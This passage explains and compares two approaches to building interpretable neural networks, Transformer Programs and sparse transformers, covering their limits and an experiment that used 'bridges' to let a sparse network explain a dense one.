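Neither group trained the other's kind of network, so any comparison between them is indirect. Prescribing the form of every statement produces a program that people can run, step through and test, and it is clear where each variable comes from. But gradient descent often fails to find good statements, even for tasks that a person could program in a few lines. Limiting only the number of weights lets gradient descent adjust the remaining weights smoothly, and the resulting networks can learn much of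 a programming language. People then have to work out what each unit means, and a unit may have several meanings.

The results suggest that sparsity is the better constraint for studying language models, and that a prescribed form is better for small tasks where someone needs to check the complete rule. A prescribed form might still work for language, because the failures come at least partly from training. With either constraint, researchers have explained how their larger networks produce single answers or perform single skills, but they haven't explained any of those networks in full.

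Transformer Programs and sparse transformers are both much more limited than the language models in use in late 2026. Transformer Programs have handled sentences of up to 64 words and can't generate text. Sparse transformers can predict text, but the main ones process at most 256 tokens at a time and have a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens, all for Python code.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse network to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, using small translators called bridges to convert one network's activity into the other's. For a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they set one channel in the sparse network to the value it would have for a single quotation mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense network. The dense network's probability of closing the string with a single quotation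 mark rose steeply. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect, and the dense network had only four layers.
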